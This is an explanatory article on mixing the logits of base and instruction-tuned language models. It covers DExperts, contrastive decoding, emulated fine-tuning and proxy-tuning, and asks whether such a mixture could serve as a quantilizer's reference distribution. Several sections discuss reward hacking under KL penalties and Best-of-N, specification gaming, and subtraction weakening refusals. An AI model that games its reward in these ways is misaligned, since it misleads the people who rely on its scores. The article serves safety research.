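# Mixing the logits of base and instruction-tuned language models to set a reference distribution

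## Reference distributions, logits and the quantilizer's bound on harm

Logit mixing generates text from two language models at once. At each step, both models score every possible next word, and a program adds their scores with adjustable weights and uses the result to choose the next word. The two models are usually a base model, which has only been pretrained on a large body of text, and a tuned model, which is the same network after further training on instructions and human preferences. Engineers mix them to get some of the behaviour of each without training a third model.

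Mixing logits may also be useful in AI safety. Some proposals for limiting how hard an AI system optimizes start with a trusted distribution over answers, called the reference distribution, and cap the system's expected harm at some multiple of the reference's expected harm. The cap is therefore useful only if the reference's expected harm is low. Judging whether a blend of a base and a tuned model would make a good reference takes both experiments and probability theory.

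### Logits, softmax and two ways to mix

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary. Logits can be negative and have no fixed sum. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results. That sum is the normaliser, written Z.

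For example, a base model with a vocabulary of three tokens might be given the prompt "My neighbour plays loud music at night, so I will". The tokens are "talk" (to him), "move" (away) and "poison" (his dog), and their logits are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Adding the same constant to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

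The program writes an answer by drawing a token, appending it to the text and repeating. The probability of the answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the network to make this product as large as possible on real text, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) analyse as maximum likelihood in *The Coverage Principle*. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* lists falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and buggy code among the undesirable content that a model learns to imitate from this text.

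Suppose tuning changes the three logits to 4, 1 and −2. The probability of "poison" drops to 0.2%, as intended, but the probability of "move" also drops, from 24.5% to 4.7%, even though there was nothing wrong with that answer. Real models narrow in the same way. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), tuning typically cuts the effective number of continuations by a factor of two to five.

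There are two obvious ways to blend the models, and they give different results. A program can average the logits, with weight 1−λ on the base model and λ on the tuned one. A logit is a log-probability plus a constant, so a weighted sum of logits corresponds to a product of powers, and the result is the geometric mixture:

p_λ = p0^(1−λ) · p1^λ / Z

Here p0 and p1 are the probabilities from the base and tuned models, and λ is the mixing scale. The program can also average the probabilities instead of the logits, (1−λ)·p0 + λ·p1, which gives the arithmetic mixture.

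| | talk | move | poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (λ = 0) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Tuned model (λ = 1) | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Geometric mixture, λ = 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic mixture, λ = 0.5 | 80.8% | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| Geometric mixture, λ = 2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.005% |

In the geometric mixture, a very low probability under either model pulls the mixed probability down, so "poison" falls to 1.6%. The arithmetic mixture at λ = 0.5 always keeps at least half of the base model's probability, and "poison" stays at 4.6%. The last row extrapolates beyond the tuned model, exaggerating whatever tuning changed. Only the geometric mixture allows this in general, because the arithmetic formula at λ = 2 would give "poison" a negative probability.

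### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. *New paper*, the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, describes the problem with systems that simply maximise a utility function. The function rarely covers everything its designers care about. For example, a function that measures only money made on the stock market doesn't penalise causing a crash. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the top-scoring slice of a reference distribution. If that distribution reflects what people would plausibly do, the quantilizer will seldom pick a plan to reduce cancer deaths by spreading some other fatal illness, even though the plan may score well.

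The quantilizer ranks all answers by utility, best first, and keeps answers from the top of the list until their reference probabilities add up to q. If the last answer would push the total past q, the quantilizer counts only as much of that answer's probability as is needed to reach q. It then divides each kept probability by q so that they sum to one. With q = 1, the quantilizer is the reference distribution itself. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximizer restricted to answers the reference can produce.

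The proof of the guarantee takes three lines. Let ref(a) be the reference probability of answer a, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) its harm. The harm can't be negative, but nobody needs to know its value.

1. Q(a) ≤ ref(a)/q for every answer a, because the procedure either divides a probability by q or lowers it further.
2. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add over all answers: Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ ref(a)·c(a).
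3. The two sums are expected harms, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference's.

Suppose a reference produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws, and count each such answer as one unit of harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 then produces one at most once in 100 draws. It reaches that limit only if every harmful answer ranks in the top 1%, as happens when the utility function scores harmful answers above harmless ones. If harmful answers are scattered evenly through the ranking, the rate stays at one in 10,000. Now suppose the reference produces a harmful answer once in 50 draws. The bound is then two harmful answers per draw, which rules nothing out, since the entire top 1% could be harmful. The bound is useful only if the reference's rate of harm is well below q.

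Of all strategies that respect the limit in the first line, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility, because it gives the best answers as much probability as the limit allows. *Another view of quantilizers* derives the same rule by treating the utility function as an estimate that is accurate on average over the reference distribution. If the errors are assumed to fall in the worst possible places, the best cautious policy is a quantilizer.

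*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the written utility and a hidden part, and shows that the guarantee requires an upper limit on the hidden part. For example, if two answers are equally likely, one with a hidden benefit of 100 and the other with a hidden harm of 100, the reference breaks even on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that happens to rank the harmful answer first will choose it every time and lose 100, and it would lose a million if the hidden values were that large. Counting only harm, as in the derivation above, restores the inequality, but then the reference's harm must be small before subtracting the good it does. Carey also proves that a strategy has no guarantee if it gives any probability to an answer that the reference gives none. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a reference language model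 sampled without truncation gives every answer some probability, however small.

MIRI also mentions repetition as a weakness. The factor 1/q applies to each choice, so two successive choices at q = 0.01 can make a particular pair of answers 10,000 times likelier. Quantilizing every token of a 50-token answer, even at the mild setting of q = 0.5, would allow a factor of 2 to the power 50, about a million billion. A quantilizer for a language model therefore has to select among whole answers, using a reference distribution over whole answers.

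In practice, a program can draw N answers and return the one with the highest utility, a method known as Best-of-N. It can return answer a only if a is among the N draws, which has probability at most N·ref(a). The same cost bound therefore holds with N in place of 1/q.

Quantilizers showed modest benefits in Carey's experiments, which used three simulated control tasks where the given reward differed from the true one. Agents trained to maximise the given reward exploited the difference in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those agents. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation of human demonstrations in one task, where the agent controls a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied.

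The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* is sceptical about using a language model as the reference. Harder selection makes the output more capable, but it also favours answers further from the typical ones that people had reason to trust, perhaps including text in the voice of a deceptive AI. Selection also requires many samples, since a hundred draws amount to under seven bits of optimization. A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant only to be safer than systems that aren't generative models, not to make generative models safer. That seems right, and it means the safety has to come from the reference.

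### Reward with a KL penalty

Language-model training commonly uses a smoother kind of soft optimization. The trainer looks for a distribution π that maximises

E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from π, of log(π(y)/ref(y)). *Lecture 10*, published on the website of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the penalty to dialogue agents of 2017. In current practice, according to the textbook, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model.

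The problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Written in terms of π*, the objective is β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. The KL penalty tilts the reference but leaves every answer some probability, whereas a quantilizer cuts the reference off at a threshold.

The tilt also limits harm if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Z is then at least 1, so no answer becomes more than e^(1/β) times likelier, and β of about 0.22 gives the same factor of 100 as q = 0.01. If rewards have no upper limit, the factor has none either. Limiting the KL divergence alone is a poor substitute, because the divergence is an average. For example, raising the probability of a disaster from one in a million to one in a hundred, while leaving everything else in proportion, makes the disaster 10,000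 times likelier but gives a KL divergence of only about 0.08. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of about 4.6 from its reference, yet can't make anything more than 100 times likelier. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) reports an argument by some researchers that KL regularization is too weak to reliably prevent reward hacking, meaning high scores earned from mistakes in the reward. This averaging may be part of why they think so.

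β is hard to choose. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* that too little regularization lets reward hacking erode the model's abilities, while too much leaves the model barely aligned.

### Coverage, and the case for mixing

A reference that only ever produced the sentence "I can't help with that" would do very little harm, but selecting among its outputs would never yield anything useful. It lacks coverage, which is the probability a reference gives to good answers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage by the average number of draws needed to see one of the best answers. If the best answers to a prompt have total probability g, this number is 1/g, and averaging it over prompts gives their measure C. A small C means good coverage. Best-of-N then misses the best answers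 with probability at most C/N. Chen and colleagues prove that a slightly finer version of coverage is both necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N to succeed.

Low coverage of good answers requires a small q. If good answers make up one draw in 1,000 and q is 0.01, even a perfect ranking fills only a tenth of the top slice with good answers. Getting a good answer reliably requires lowering q to 0.001, which loosens the bound on harm from 100 to 1,000 times the reference's harm. A smaller q also makes errors in the ranking matter more. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that Best-of-N with an imperfect reward model suffers from reward hacking when N is large.

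Let h be the probability that the reference produces something harmful, and g the probability that it produces something good. Setting q equal to g bounds the chance of harm at h/g, so the ratio matters rather than h alone. Suppose a base model is harmful once in 100 draws and finds a rare good answer once in 50, which gives a bound of one half. If its tuned version is harmful only once in 100,000 draws but finds the good answer only once in 50,000, the bound is still one half. A mixture that was harmful once in 10,000 draws and good once in 500 would lower the bound to one in 20.

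Real models face a version of this dilemma. The base model produces a wide range of text, some of it harmful, and tuning makes it safer but narrower. In one comparison in *The Alignment Tax* (2026), ten answers to the same question fell into 9.26 distinct groups on average for a base model and 3.58 for its tuned version. For ordinary requests the narrowing may well be a gain, since much of what tuning removes is bad. But tuning may also remove unusual good answers, and average reward can hide their loss. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which a base model needs at most six draws on average to find the best answer. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, started from that model, makes the best answer exponentially rare for a long stretch of training while the average reward keeps rising. A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to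 permit near-optimal reward is also weak enough to permit the collapse. They designed the case to be bad, and training eventually recovers, but a model that stopped partway would have a higher average reward and worse coverage than the base model.

A mixture might do better than either model if, as λ rises, harm falls faster than coverage does. It is unclear whether λ is a principled control or has to be set by trial and error. The closed-form solution above gives some reason to think it is principled, because if the tuned model is the base model tilted by a reward, λ might set the size of the tilt. It is also unclear whether the mixture has a probability density that a bound can use. For either model alone, multiplying the token probabilities gives the exact probability of an answer. Mixing logits requires normalising afresh at every token, whereas the closed-form solution has a single normaliser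 for all complete answers. If those are different distributions, a bound proved for one needn't hold for the other, and h, the harm on which any bound rests, would have to come from somewhere other than the two models' own records.

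## DExperts and contrastive decoding: adding and subtracting models

The formula for mixing a base model with its tuned version comes from earlier work that added and subtracted the logits of other kinds of models. DExperts did this in 2021 to make a model's output less toxic, and contrastive decoding did it in 2022 to make a large model's writing less repetitive. Newer methods have largely replaced both, but many use the same formulas and still discard unlikely tokens.

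### DExperts

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, sometimes continues a harmless prompt with insults or sexual content. To reduce this, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained two more models. They fine-tuned an "expert" on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. At each token, the program adds the scaled difference between their logits to the logits of the original model:

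z + α·(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z is the original model's logits, z⁺ the expert's, z⁻ the anti-expert's, and α the strength of the correction. The resulting probability is P·(P⁺/P⁻)^α / Z, where Z is the normalising constant. For example, at α = 2, a token ten times likelier under the anti-expert than under the expert has its probability divided by 100 before normalisation. The expert and anti-expert were both trained on online comments, so the subtraction mostly cancels their shared style and leaves the difference in toxicity.

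If the original model also serves as the anti-expert, the formula becomes (1−α)·z⁻ + α·z⁺, which is the geometric mixture with λ = α. Proxy-tuning, a later method, keeps three separate models and uses a small tuned model as the expert and its base version as the anti-expert.

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts with α = 2 on 10,000 harmless prompts, generating 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector, scored each continuation from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as toxic. They measured fluency by perplexity under a larger GPT-2 model, where lower values mean more predictable text. They measured diversity by the number of distinct word sequences relative to length.

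| | Average highest toxicity in 25 tries | Chance of a toxic text in 25 tries | Perplexity | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Expert alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 with anti-expert only | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.80 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

The expert alone was almost as toxic as GPT-2, so most of the improvement came from the difference between the expert and the anti-expert. The version with only an anti-expert uses (1+α)·z − α·z⁻, a geometric mixture of GPT-2 and the toxic model at λ = 3. It reduced toxicity considerably, but its text was less fluent and less varied. The full method kept nearly all of GPT-2's diversity, as measured by counting distinct word sequences, but this metric captures variety of wording and not coverage of good answers.

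Human raters saw a smaller improvement. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and they found the two equally fluent. They compared single continuations, most of which were probably harmless under either method.

Even the toxicity rates measured by the detector are far too high for a quantilizer. If 12.8% of prompts produce a toxic text within 25 tries, at least one text in about 180 must be toxic on average. With such a reference distribution and q = 0.01, the quantilizer's bound would allow a toxic answer more than half the time.

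In these tests, raising the scale α from 1.0 to 2.2 lowered toxicity and raised perplexity along a smooth curve. A second experiment, which steered text towards positive or negative sentiment, gave a similar curve for α between −3.4 and 3.4, with diminishing returns at the ends.

Later results were less uniform. *UniDetox* (2025) found that DExperts preserved diversity but that its performance varied between models. On OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, DExperts removed less toxicity than a baseline that used text sampled from GPT-2. The toxicity detector has also changed, so *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) recomputed all its baselines' scores. The 2021 figures are therefore best compared only with one another.

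### Contrastive decoding and the plausibility cut-off

Contrastive decoding needs no specially trained helpers. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, started from a familiar problem: choosing the most probable text produces repetition, while sampling often drifts off topic. Small models have these faults more severely than large ones, so a small model can serve as a general-purpose anti-expert. They used OPT-13B, with 13 billion parameters, as the expert and OPT-125M, about a hundred times smaller, as the "amateur". The score of a token is

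log p_expert − log p_amateur

The score depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so a token can score highly even if both models give it a tiny probability. In one example from the paper, where the right continuation was a year, the expert gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion. The amateur's probability was about 37,500 times lower, so "NetMessage" received the highest score of all. Obvious tokens can score too low for the same reason. After "unic", both models gave the ending of "unicorn" a probability near 99%, so its score was close to zero.

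Li and colleagues therefore added a plausibility cut-off. The program keeps only tokens whose probability under the expert is at least a tenth of the top token's, and compares scores among those. The cut-off excludes "NetMessage" and leaves only the ending of "unicorn", which the program selects.

In this made-up example, the prompt is "Marie Curie was born in" and only four tokens are possible. The expert's top token has a probability of 60%, so the cut-off is 6%. The last two columns show the result of sampling tokens in proportion to the ratio.

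| | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | Sampled without cut-off | Sampled with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 60% | 85% | 0.71 | 0.7% | 20.1% |
| Warsaw | 35% | 12.5% | 2.8 | 2.7% | 79.9% |
| Poland | 5% | 2.5% | 2 | 1.9% | 0 |
| xylophone | 0.001% | 0.00001% | 100 | 94.8% | 0 |

Without the cut-off, the program nearly always writes "xylophone". With it, the program usually writes "Warsaw", a correct answer that the expert alone ranks second. But the cut-off also removes "Poland", another correct answer.

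*Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (O'Brien and Lewis, 2023) rewrote the method as (1+β) times the expert's logits minus β times the amateur's. If the amateur is the base model and the expert is the tuned model, this is the geometric mixture with λ = 1+β. The original method corresponds to the limit as λ goes to infinity, where only the ratio of the two models' probabilities matters. At λ = 1.5 with no cut-off, "xylophone" in the example would have a probability of about 0.009%, because the expert's low probability still lowers its score. The cut-off is therefore much less necessary at a moderate λ than in the original method.

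The original method needed its cut-off. When Li and colleagues removed it in one test, the score on MAUVE, which measures similarity to human text on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Human raters also compared the method, with the cut-off, to nucleus sampling, a standard technique that samples from the most probable tokens. They preferred the method's coherence 2.6 times as often as they preferred that of nucleus sampling.

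### Zero probabilities and missing distributions

The cut-off is a serious problem for a reference distribution because it sets the probability of some tokens to exactly zero, and one such token gives a whole answer zero probability. Longer answers are more likely to contain one. For example, if 2% of the tokens the expert samples freely fall below the cut-off, only about 36% of its 50-token answers could still appear with the cut-off, and under 2% of its 200-token answers.

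The cut-off removes answers that contain an improbable token, whether or not they are harmful. A harmful answer made entirely of probable tokens survives, and renormalising may make it more likely. If the cut-off removes every good answer to a prompt, sampling cannot produce one. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) describes a model asked whether a picture contained a mobile phone. The model gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%, so a cut-off at a tenth of the top probability removed "yes". "No" was correct, but the cut-off would have removed "yes" even if "yes" had been correct. The cut-off also sets some probabilities to exactly zero, which causes problems for density ratios between the mixture and the models it came from.

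Another problem with the original contrastive decoding is that it doesn't sample. It runs a beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the five with the highest scores at each step. Running it again on the same prompt gives the same text. Even if we treat this as a distribution, all its probability is on one answer, so a quantilizer would have nothing to choose from.

Several variants do sample:

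- DExperts samples, but first restricts the original model to its most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 90%. The helpers can't bring back a token that this step removes.
- Li and colleagues tried sampling from their scores with the cut-off in place. MAUVE fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and the text became more repetitive.
- O'Brien and Lewis mostly took the top-scoring token, but sampled when they wanted several attempts at a problem so that they could take the majority answer.
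- *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) sampled about 100 million tokens of training text within the cut-off, and warns that the cut-off may under-represent rare constructions.
- *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) writes the mixture with an explicit normaliser and treats the cut-off as optional. It needs exact token probabilities because it speeds up generation by letting a small model draft tokens, which the program then checks against the mixture.

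A sampled version without the cut-off is the natural candidate for a reference, since it leaves every answer some probability.

### When subtraction helps

Contrastive decoding can improve results, but the best scale depends on the models. O'Brien and Lewis tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Meta's LLaMA models as experts and a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur. The 65-billion-parameter expert solved 51.0% of the problems alone (λ = 1), 57.7% at λ = 1.25 and 44.6% at λ = 2. The 30-billion-parameter expert's accuracy rose from 35.2% alone to 42.0% at λ = 2, the same setting that hurt the larger model. At λ = 1.5 the method also slightly reduced the larger model's accuracy on factual questions, from 72.2% to 69.9% on one test.

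Studies disagree about whether the subtraction or the cut-off produces the gains. In image captioning, the subtraction seems to contribute little. The amateur there is usually the same model with a degraded input, such as a noisy picture, and the aim is to avoid mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the share of one model's captions that mentioned an absent object. It was 57.4% with ordinary sampling, 57.2% with the noisy-picture method, 53.4% with the cut-off alone and 50.0% when always choosing the most probable token. Keeping the cut-off but replacing the subtraction with random noise of similar size gave 51.4%. Yin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for yes-or-no questions about pictures. They found that the cut-off makes sampling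 behave almost like always choosing the most probable token, which usually works better on such questions.

The text experiments suggest the opposite. In the synthetic-data study, training on a mixture of real and contrastively sampled text raised a small model's average task performance by 4.9% over training on real text alone. Ordinary sampled text raised it by 3.0%, and text sampled with only the cut-off by 0.7%. The amateur was an early checkpoint of the same model, saved after 500 training steps. O'Brien and Lewis likewise found that the cut-off alone helped with a single sampled attempt, but not when they took a majority vote over many attempts.

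These results fit together because subtraction cancels what the two models share and amplifies the rest. Bendre and colleagues found that the degraded-input models still carried most of the information about which objects were present, so that information largely cancelled out. An early checkpoint, by contrast, lacks much of what the finished model has learned. *LightReasoner* (2025) argues that contrastive decoding needs a large gap in ability between the models, which often means a large difference in size. The early-checkpoint result suggests that the models don't need to differ in size.

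In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated training data by contrasting tuned models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their own base versions, which are the same size. At each step, they chose the token with the highest ratio of tuned to base probability among those that passed a cut-off. Other models trained on these answers beat models trained on the tuned models' ordinary answers in all nine combinations on WildBench, a test built from real user requests. However, a judge model rated the answers themselves about as highly as the ordinary ones. The difference between a tuned and a base model evidently contains useful information about following instructions, but a quality rating can't show whether amplifying that difference makes rare harmful answers more or less common.

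Subtraction can also remove caution. In visual question answering, *Lost in Contrast* (2026) found that when the instructions allow a model to decline to answer, the degraded version often declines too. Subtraction then cancels this response, turning correct abstentions into wrong answers. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, found that the method reliably corrected uncertain guesses and false claims that there was no audio, but was relatively poor at correcting faulty reasoning or confident false statements. This is worrying for safety because confident errors are harder for users to notice.

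Some recent work therefore varies the correction by token or by request. *Thinking by Subtraction* (2026) applies it only where the model is uncertain about the next token. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) argues that adding or subtracting the token probabilities associated with refusal by a fixed rule can't both reduce unnecessary refusals and keep the model safe, because subtracting them from every answer also weakens the necessary refusals. A single λ for all prompts may have the same problem.

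## Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning: moving a small model's tuning to a large one

DExperts relied on helper models trained for the purpose. Many developers now release each language model in several sizes, with a base and a tuned version of each, and a small pair can serve as the helpers without further training. Two groups developed this idea at about the same time. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) called the method emulated fine-tuning in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, and Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) called it proxy-tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*.

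Both methods take the difference between a small model's logits before and after tuning and add it to the logits of a large base model. The aim is usually to save compute, since tuning a model with 7 billion parameters takes much less than tuning one with 70 billion. A reference distribution made this way could combine the large base model's wide coverage with the restraint the small model learned from tuning.

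### The formula and the implicit reward

The formula is the one from DExperts, with the small tuned model as the expert and the small base model as the anti-expert:

z_large + α·(z_tuned − z_base)

where z_large stands for the large base model's logits and α is again the strength of the correction. In terms of probabilities, this is

P_large · (p1/p0)^α / Z

where p0 and p1 are the probabilities from the small base and small tuned models. Setting α = 0 gives the large base model unchanged, and both groups mainly used α = 1. A geometric mixture of a base and a tuned model runs between two models that people can test separately. With three models, only the end at α = 0 is an existing model, and any other value of α gives a system with no track record of its own.

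Mitchell and colleagues derive the formula from reward maximisation with a KL penalty, whose solution is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and normalised. That solution turns a reward into a model. Taking logarithms and solving for r turns a model back into a reward:

r(y) = β·log(p1(y)/p0(y)) + β·log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it does not affect the resulting probabilities. Dropping it and setting β to 1 leaves log(p1(y)/p0(y)), the implicit reward. An answer that tuning made ten times more likely has an implicit reward of about 2.3, and one that tuning made ten times less likely has about −2.3.

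Combining this reward with the small base model gives back the small tuned model. Emulated fine-tuning keeps the reward but replaces the small base model with the large one. The resulting distribution best trades off the small pair's implicit reward against KL divergence from the large base model. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) includes α in the same derivation, where it multiplies the reward, so doubling α is equivalent to halving the KL penalty.

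Mitchell and colleagues point out that the derivation applies to any tuned model, even one trained without a reward. The implicit reward therefore reflects everything that tuning changed, including side effects. In the earlier example of the noisy neighbour, the harmless answer "move" has an implicit reward of −1.6 and "poison" has −3.6, so a larger α lowers both relative to "talk".

The implicit reward of an answer is the sum of the log-probability differences at each token. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses this to show that the implicit reward has the same form as the score in contrastive decoding. Computing the normaliser over whole answers is infeasible, so Mitchell and colleagues normalise at each token, which they describe as an approximation.

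### The Yo-Yo Ma example

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small base model gives high probability to his year of birth, the correct city and an incorrect city. The small tuned model outputs a city, but not reliably the correct one. The large base model gets the facts right but is as likely to output the year as the place. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation at α = 1.

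| | 1955 | Paris | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Small tuned model | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| Ratio of tuned to base | 0.04 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Large base model | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| Combined | 3.0% | 92.2% | 4.9% |

None of the three models has "Paris" as its most probable answer, but the combination gives it 92%. The small pair raises the odds of a city over a year, while the large model makes Paris more probable than Boston. Both cities have the same ratio in the small pair, so the odds between them stay at 19 to 1, as in the large base model, however large α is. Whenever two answers have the same ratio, the odds between them depend only on the large base model. This is helpful when the large model is more accurate about geography, but less so if one of the answers is harmful in a way that the small pair's ratios don't reflect.

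### What emulated fine-tuning found

Mitchell and colleagues wanted to know which abilities come from pretraining and which from tuning. They used three families of models: Llama-1 with its tuned version Vicuna, Llama-2 with its chat version, and Falcon with its instruction-tuned version. The small models had 7 billion parameters, and the large ones had 33 to 180 billion. The prompts were 256 everyday requests from a dialogue dataset released by Anthropic and 256 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

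For each prompt they compared four systems: the small tuned model, the large tuned model, the large base model with the small model's tuning, and the small base model with the large model's tuning. They used GPT-4 to estimate the probability that a critical user would find each answer satisfactory and to check the answers for factual errors.

Scaling up pretraining mostly improved factual accuracy, while scaling up fine-tuning mostly improved helpfulness. Averaged over model families and datasets, the large base model with the small model's tuning closed nearly 70% of the factuality gap between the small and large tuned models. Its gains in helpfulness were smaller. This fits the Yo-Yo Ma example, where the facts come from the large model and the manner of answering comes from the two small ones.

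The factuality scores depend heavily on GPT-4's judgement. Mitchell and colleagues asked people to check 100 answers for factual errors, and they agreed with GPT-4 only 61% of the time. GPT-4 had found errors in about half of these answers. The researchers then examined 30 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them. GPT-4 may well have been the better checker, but the sample is small and the researchers were settling disagreements in their own study.

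For a reference distribution, the sampling method matters as much as the scores. Mitchell and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and in their main experiments they didn't discard unlikely tokens. Contrastive decoding failed without its cut-off, but emulated fine-tuning produced usable text from the full distribution.

Rare tokens can still get too much probability. At α = 1, the formula is equivalent to multiplying the small tuned model's probability for a token by the ratio of the large base model's probability to the small base model's. This ratio can be huge if the small base model gives the token almost no probability. For example, a token with a probability of 0.001% under the small tuned model and a ratio of 5,000 would rise to 5% before normalisation.

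As a remedy, Mitchell and colleagues tried applying the ratio only to the small tuned model's most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 95%, and setting it to 1 for all others. This reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt for Llama-2, but stricter thresholds of 90% and 80% raised them to 0.352 and 0.348. The improvement at 95% is about three errors in 256 prompts, so it could easily be chance. Even so, this method suits a reference distribution better than the cut-off in contrastive decoding, because it leaves unlikely tokens with the small tuned model's probability instead of setting them to zero.

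### Blending helpfulness with harmlessness

In another experiment, Mitchell and colleagues varied the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. They tuned two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 with direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. One copy learned only from judgements of helpfulness and the other only from judgements of harmlessness. The program then combined their implicit rewards, with weight w on the helpful model and 1−w on the harmless one:

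z_large + w·(z_helpful − z_base) + (1−w)·(z_harmless − z_base)

As w changed, GPT-4's helpfulness ratings and the share of harmful answers moved along a smooth curve. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter base model with the 70-billion-parameter one made answers more helpful at every given share of harmful ones. The larger model's extra knowledge didn't undo what the small model had learned about avoiding harmful answers, at least on these prompts.

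The experiment shows that harm can respond smoothly to a change in logit weights. But the weights on the two rewards always add up to 1, so the total amount of tuning is the same at every point on the curve. In a mixture of a base and a tuned model, the amount of tuning falls towards zero as λ falls, and the experiment doesn't show how harm changes in that case.

### Proxy-tuning

Liu and colleagues tested the same formula on four standard benchmarks: AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions; GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; ToxiGen, which presents lists of hateful statements and checks whether the model adds another; and TruthfulQA, a set of often misleading questions. They used the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and its chat version as the small pair and applied the difference to the 13- and 70-billion-parameter base models. The table gives the results for the larger of these.

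| | AlpacaFarm win rate | GSM8K accuracy | ToxiGen toxic answers | TruthfulQA true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B tuned model alone | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 81.3% |
| 70B base model alone | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% | 53.9% |
| 70B base with 7B tuning | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 85.1% |
| 70B model tuned directly | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 79.6% |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed an average of 88% of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter base model and its directly tuned version. Results varied widely by task. Proxy-tuning closed only about half the gap in mathematics, but it did better than direct tuning on the open-ended TruthfulQA questions. Its answers there were true 92.3% of the time, against 85.8% for the directly tuned model, and were almost as informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that changing a model's weights may damage some knowledge that adjusting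 its outputs would leave intact.

The 88% figure also makes the large model's contribution look bigger than it was. The 70-billion-parameter base model does badly on these tests mainly because it doesn't follow instructions, while the small tuned model does. By the same measure, the small tuned model alone would close about 76% of the gap. On ToxiGen, its toxicity rate was already 0.0%, so adding the large model couldn't lower it.

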